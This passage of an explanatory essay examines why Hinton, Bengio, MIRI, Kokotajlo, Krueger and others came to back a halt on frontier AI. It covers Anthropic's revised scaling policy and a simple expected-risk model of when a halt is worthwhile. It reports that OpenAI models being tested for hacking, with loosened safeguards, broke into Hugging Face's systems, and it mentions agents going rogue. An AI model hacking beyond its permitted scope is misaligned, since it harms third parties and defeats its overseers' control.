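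He adopted Hinton's argument that human-level AI would quickly become superhuman. Speech carries about 39 bits per second, and computers can share what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster. A machine that reasoned only as well as a person would still have that advantage.

Bengio signed the pause letter in March 2023. The reasons he gives are largely about misuse, such as someone cheaply retraining a harmless model for malicious purposes or turning a chatbot into an agent that acts on the internet. He then describes reading more AI safety research and concluding that nobody knows how to make an AI agent controllable. If his account is chronological, he called for a pause before reaching the conclusion that became his main reason for wanting one.

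Bengio found the change unpleasant. He told TIME that it was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb. He believes that many researchers dismiss the danger because accepting it would mean questioning the value of their own work, and he admits that biases probably still affect his own thinking. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that he was setting out the arguments partly because he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry". This makes it less likely that he was looking for a cause to champion, though it doesn't show that he was right.

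Hinton and Bengio revised their timelines in the same few months, for overlapping reasons, and then disagreed about the pause letter. Hinton refused to sign because he expected the research to move to China. Bengio's essay barely discusses whether anyone would comply. It focuses on what to do when nobody knows the odds, using a story about two physicists in 1939. Enrico Fermi thought there was a 10% chance that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and considered it cautious to play the possibility down. Leo Szilard thought caution meant assuming it would happen and preparing. Bengio thinks scientists should, like Fermi, avoid claims they can't support, but should make decisions as Szilard did.

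### The other cases

For most of the others, one change clearly mattered more than the rest:

| Who | What mainly changed | When they acted on it publicly |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | It came to think that governments might agree to stop | January 2024 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | He lost confidence in OpenAI and wanted to speak freely | Resigned in 2024, signed the prohibition in October 2025 |
| David Krueger | He became free to campaign on a danger he had feared since before he entered the field | Left the UK government in early 2024, launched Evitable in late 2025 |
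| Jacob Coxon | He became more worried about the speed of AI progress and about control | September 2026 |

The categories overlap. MIRI's staff also became a little more pessimistic about alignment. Kokotajlo's loss of confidence in his employer is partly a belief about danger, since the risk depends on who builds the technology and how carefully. Krueger had already spoken publicly about the risk before he left government, when he initiated the 2023 extinction statement.

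Only MIRI changed its position mainly because it thought stopping had become more feasible, and it still considered an agreement unlikely. Coxon thought recent events had made agreements between American labs more viable, but that was a smaller part of his case. Anthropic's leaders have moved the other way on feasibility. In June 2026 they expected to join a verified pause, but in November they called a pause infeasible.

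### Did the events come before the changes?

People who support a halt, or something close to one, often cite events outside their own lives, but an event could have caused a change of position only if it happened first.

**Faster progress** passes this test best. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out before Hinton left Google and before Bengio signed the pause letter, and both men cite what the new systems could do. It is harder to tell whether progress since then had the same effect. In December 2025, two months after signing the call for a prohibition, Hinton told Zhao (2025) that AI was advancing faster than he had anticipated and that people might not have enough time to learn how to coexist with superintelligence. But he had also complained about the speed in April, before he signed, so it may well have influenced him.

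AI began doing much of the research at the labs later still, after MIRI had announced its strategy and Kokotajlo had left OpenAI. Both had acted on a forecast that this would happen. Coxon and the lab employees who asked for pacing tools in July 2026 could already see it happening at work. Hinton's estimate of one or two years to prepare also depends on AI helping to build its successors, but he made that estimate a year after he signed.

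**Weakened promises** by the labs are a common complaint, and the clearest example came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the original version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. In the new version, Anthropic separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

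Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, tests of dangerous abilities had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that it was high either. Slower laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Second, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards that later models would need. The research organisation RAND, for example, had described the highest level of protection against model theft as "currently not possible".

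Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if a careful lab paused alone, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to the press.

Anthropic retained some promises to delay. If it has a very capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will hold back until it is at least as safe as they are. Neither promise covers probably the most likely case, in which Anthropic's rivals are close behind and less careful. A later version of the policy, in force since July 2026, still has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

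In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word when it changed the policy in February, and that some concluded no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. But the change came two years after MIRI's announcement and four months after the call to prohibit superintelligence, so it can't explain either. The Future of Life Institute had criticised such policies in 2024 because competition would put them under pressure. For people who already thought so, the change confirmed a prediction. Coxon joined Anthropic after the change, so it had not been enough to deter him.

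The episode is a better argument for laws than for a halt in particular. It gives people who relied on the labs to stop themselves less reason to do so. Anthropic wrote in the same document that outside bodies governing all frontier developers would probably be the best way to carry out its recommendations. Campaigners have a similar reason for wanting governments to enforce a halt, although Anthropic was arguing for safety reviews.

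**The break-in at Hugging Face** came last. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had loosened the models' safeguards for the test. *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the incident prompted new calls to restrict AI. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that OpenAI promised to support a joint investigation.

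MIRI, the Future of Life Institute, Krueger, Hinton, Bengio and Kokotajlo had all taken their positions before the hacking was disclosed. Coxon's resignation and the Sanders and Casar bill came after it, and Coxon, Sanders and Casar all referred to the hacking. The lab employees' letter on pacing came out a week after the disclosure, but an appeal of that size, backed by two companies, was probably already in preparation. The incident may have persuaded some people to sign it.

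The events of 2026 seem to have changed the subject of Hinton and Bengio's demands more than their strength. Constantin reports that in October they and about 400 other scientists asked for an international body to set standards for containing models that can hack, and to keep a record of failures. That is much less than the prohibition they had already signed a call for. Hinton did treat the year's events as a vindication. People used to dismiss the idea that AI agents might go rogue and communicate among themselves, he said, but now "it's all happened".

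### Why can people who agree on the risk disagree about a halt?

In 2023 Hinton thought AI was an existential risk and a pause was unrealistic. A simple calculation shows why that can be a reasonable combination. It uses five quantities:

- p is the risk of catastrophe if nobody attempts a halt.
- q is the risk if governments attempt a halt and it holds.
- s is the chance that an attempted halt holds.
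- d is the extra risk if it fails, for example because careless developers have overtaken careful ones in the meantime.
- c is the cost of delay, such as medical advances that arrive later, expressed in the same units as the risk.

An attempted halt leads to risk q with probability s and to risk p + d with probability 1 − s, and it costs c either way. Attempting it is better if sq + (1 − s)(p + d) + c is less than p. Rearranged, the condition is:

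s(p − q) > (1 − s)d + c

The left side is the risk that a halt can be expected to remove, and the right side is what it can be expected to add. Suppose two people agree that p is 0.20, q is 0.10, d is 0.05 and c is 0.01. All these numbers are invented. They disagree only about s:

| Chance that the halt holds (s) | Expected benefit | Expected harm and cost | Is the halt better? |
|---|---|---|---|
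| 0.3 | 0.030 | 0.045 | No |
| 0.4 | 0.040 | 0.040 | Equal |
| 0.7 | 0.070 | 0.025 | Yes |

Two people who both see a 20% chance of catastrophe can disagree about whether to halt frontier AI. Learning more about AI itself won't settle their disagreement. They would have to discuss inspections, smuggling and what China wants.

A person who becomes more worried raises p, the probability of disaster. If p were 0.90 and a successful halt cut it in half, a halt would be worth attempting even if it had only a 12% chance of holding. This is roughly the position of MIRI, which is nearly certain of disaster and doubts that governments will cooperate. A person who becomes more hopeful about governments raises s, the probability that a halt holds. Someone who only becomes willing to speak has not changed any of these estimates.

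People also disagree about q. Kokotajlo's group doubts that researchers would learn much about alignment during a shutdown. If a successful halt lowered the risk only from 0.20 to 0.18, it would need about an 86% chance of holding. Hinton's bus, by contrast, is an easy case because a passenger who stays off it is certain to avoid the crash and loses only the journey. In the formula, s would be 1, and q and d would be 0.

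Hinton rejected a pause in 2023 but signed a call to prohibit superintelligence in 2025, perhaps partly because the prohibition would delay fewer of AI's benefits. He had opposed stopping AI partly because it could help in medicine and other fields. A ban on superintelligence alone would leave most of those benefits available, at least for some years.

The model leaves out a lot. A real halt might hold for six years and then collapse, which is neither success nor failure as defined here. Also, s depends partly on how many respected people call for a halt, so someone who thinks a halt is unlikely to hold may endorse one to improve its odds.

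### Could something other than the evidence explain the changes?

Social influence played a part. Bengio learned about the danger from Russell's book, borrowed one of Hinton's arguments, and thanked his former student Krueger at the end of his essay. Colleagues who learn arguments from each other are not necessarily following a fashion, but their opinions are not independent. Hinton's and Bengio's signatures are therefore weaker evidence than those of two people who had never met.

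People's views of the technology seem to matter at least as much as the influence of those around them. Bengio knew Russell's argument by 2019 but did little about it until he had used ChatGPT, so influence alone doesn't explain the timing. It also doesn't explain why Yann LeCun, who moves in the same circles but thinks that large language models are a dead end, wasn't persuaded.

**Freedom from an employer** better explains when some people spoke out than what they believe. Hinton said he could not speak freely at Google. But he opposed a pause immediately after leaving in 2023, and did not sign a call for a prohibition until two and a half years later. Bengio was a professor throughout, and became publicly alarmed in the same season as Hinton.

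Some people also endorsed a prohibition without leaving their jobs. The Future of Life Institute noted in October 2025 that that month's signatories included researchers at frontier labs, and Business Today (2025) named one of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI. Few of these researchers signed, so fear of their employers may still keep many others quiet. Anthropic has promised not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns, but employees can also face financial pressure. Hinton said that if he had stock options and wanted to "get to a trillion dollars quickly", he would just build a huge computer and get on with it, Fortune (2026) reported. An employee with that incentive may sincerely come to believe that a halt is a bad idea. After leaving, they may change their mind because the incentive is gone, and it would be hard for anyone, including them, to know whether that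 was the reason or whether they had learned something new.

Selective press coverage probably distorts the picture most. A pioneer who turns against his own invention makes a better story than thousands of researchers whose views haven't changed. Reporters can also present the same person as a new convert several times. Wood's September 2026 headline presented Hinton as joining the calls to slow AI down, eleven months after he had signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. The BBC headline that Bengio disowned made his change sound like a breakdown, but he described months of reading and argument.

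People who considered a halt and decided against it rarely say so publicly, and nobody has counted them. Hinton, Bengio, Kokotajlo and Coxon are well known partly because they moved towards supporting one. Their accounts can show how a researcher comes to that view, but not how often this happens.
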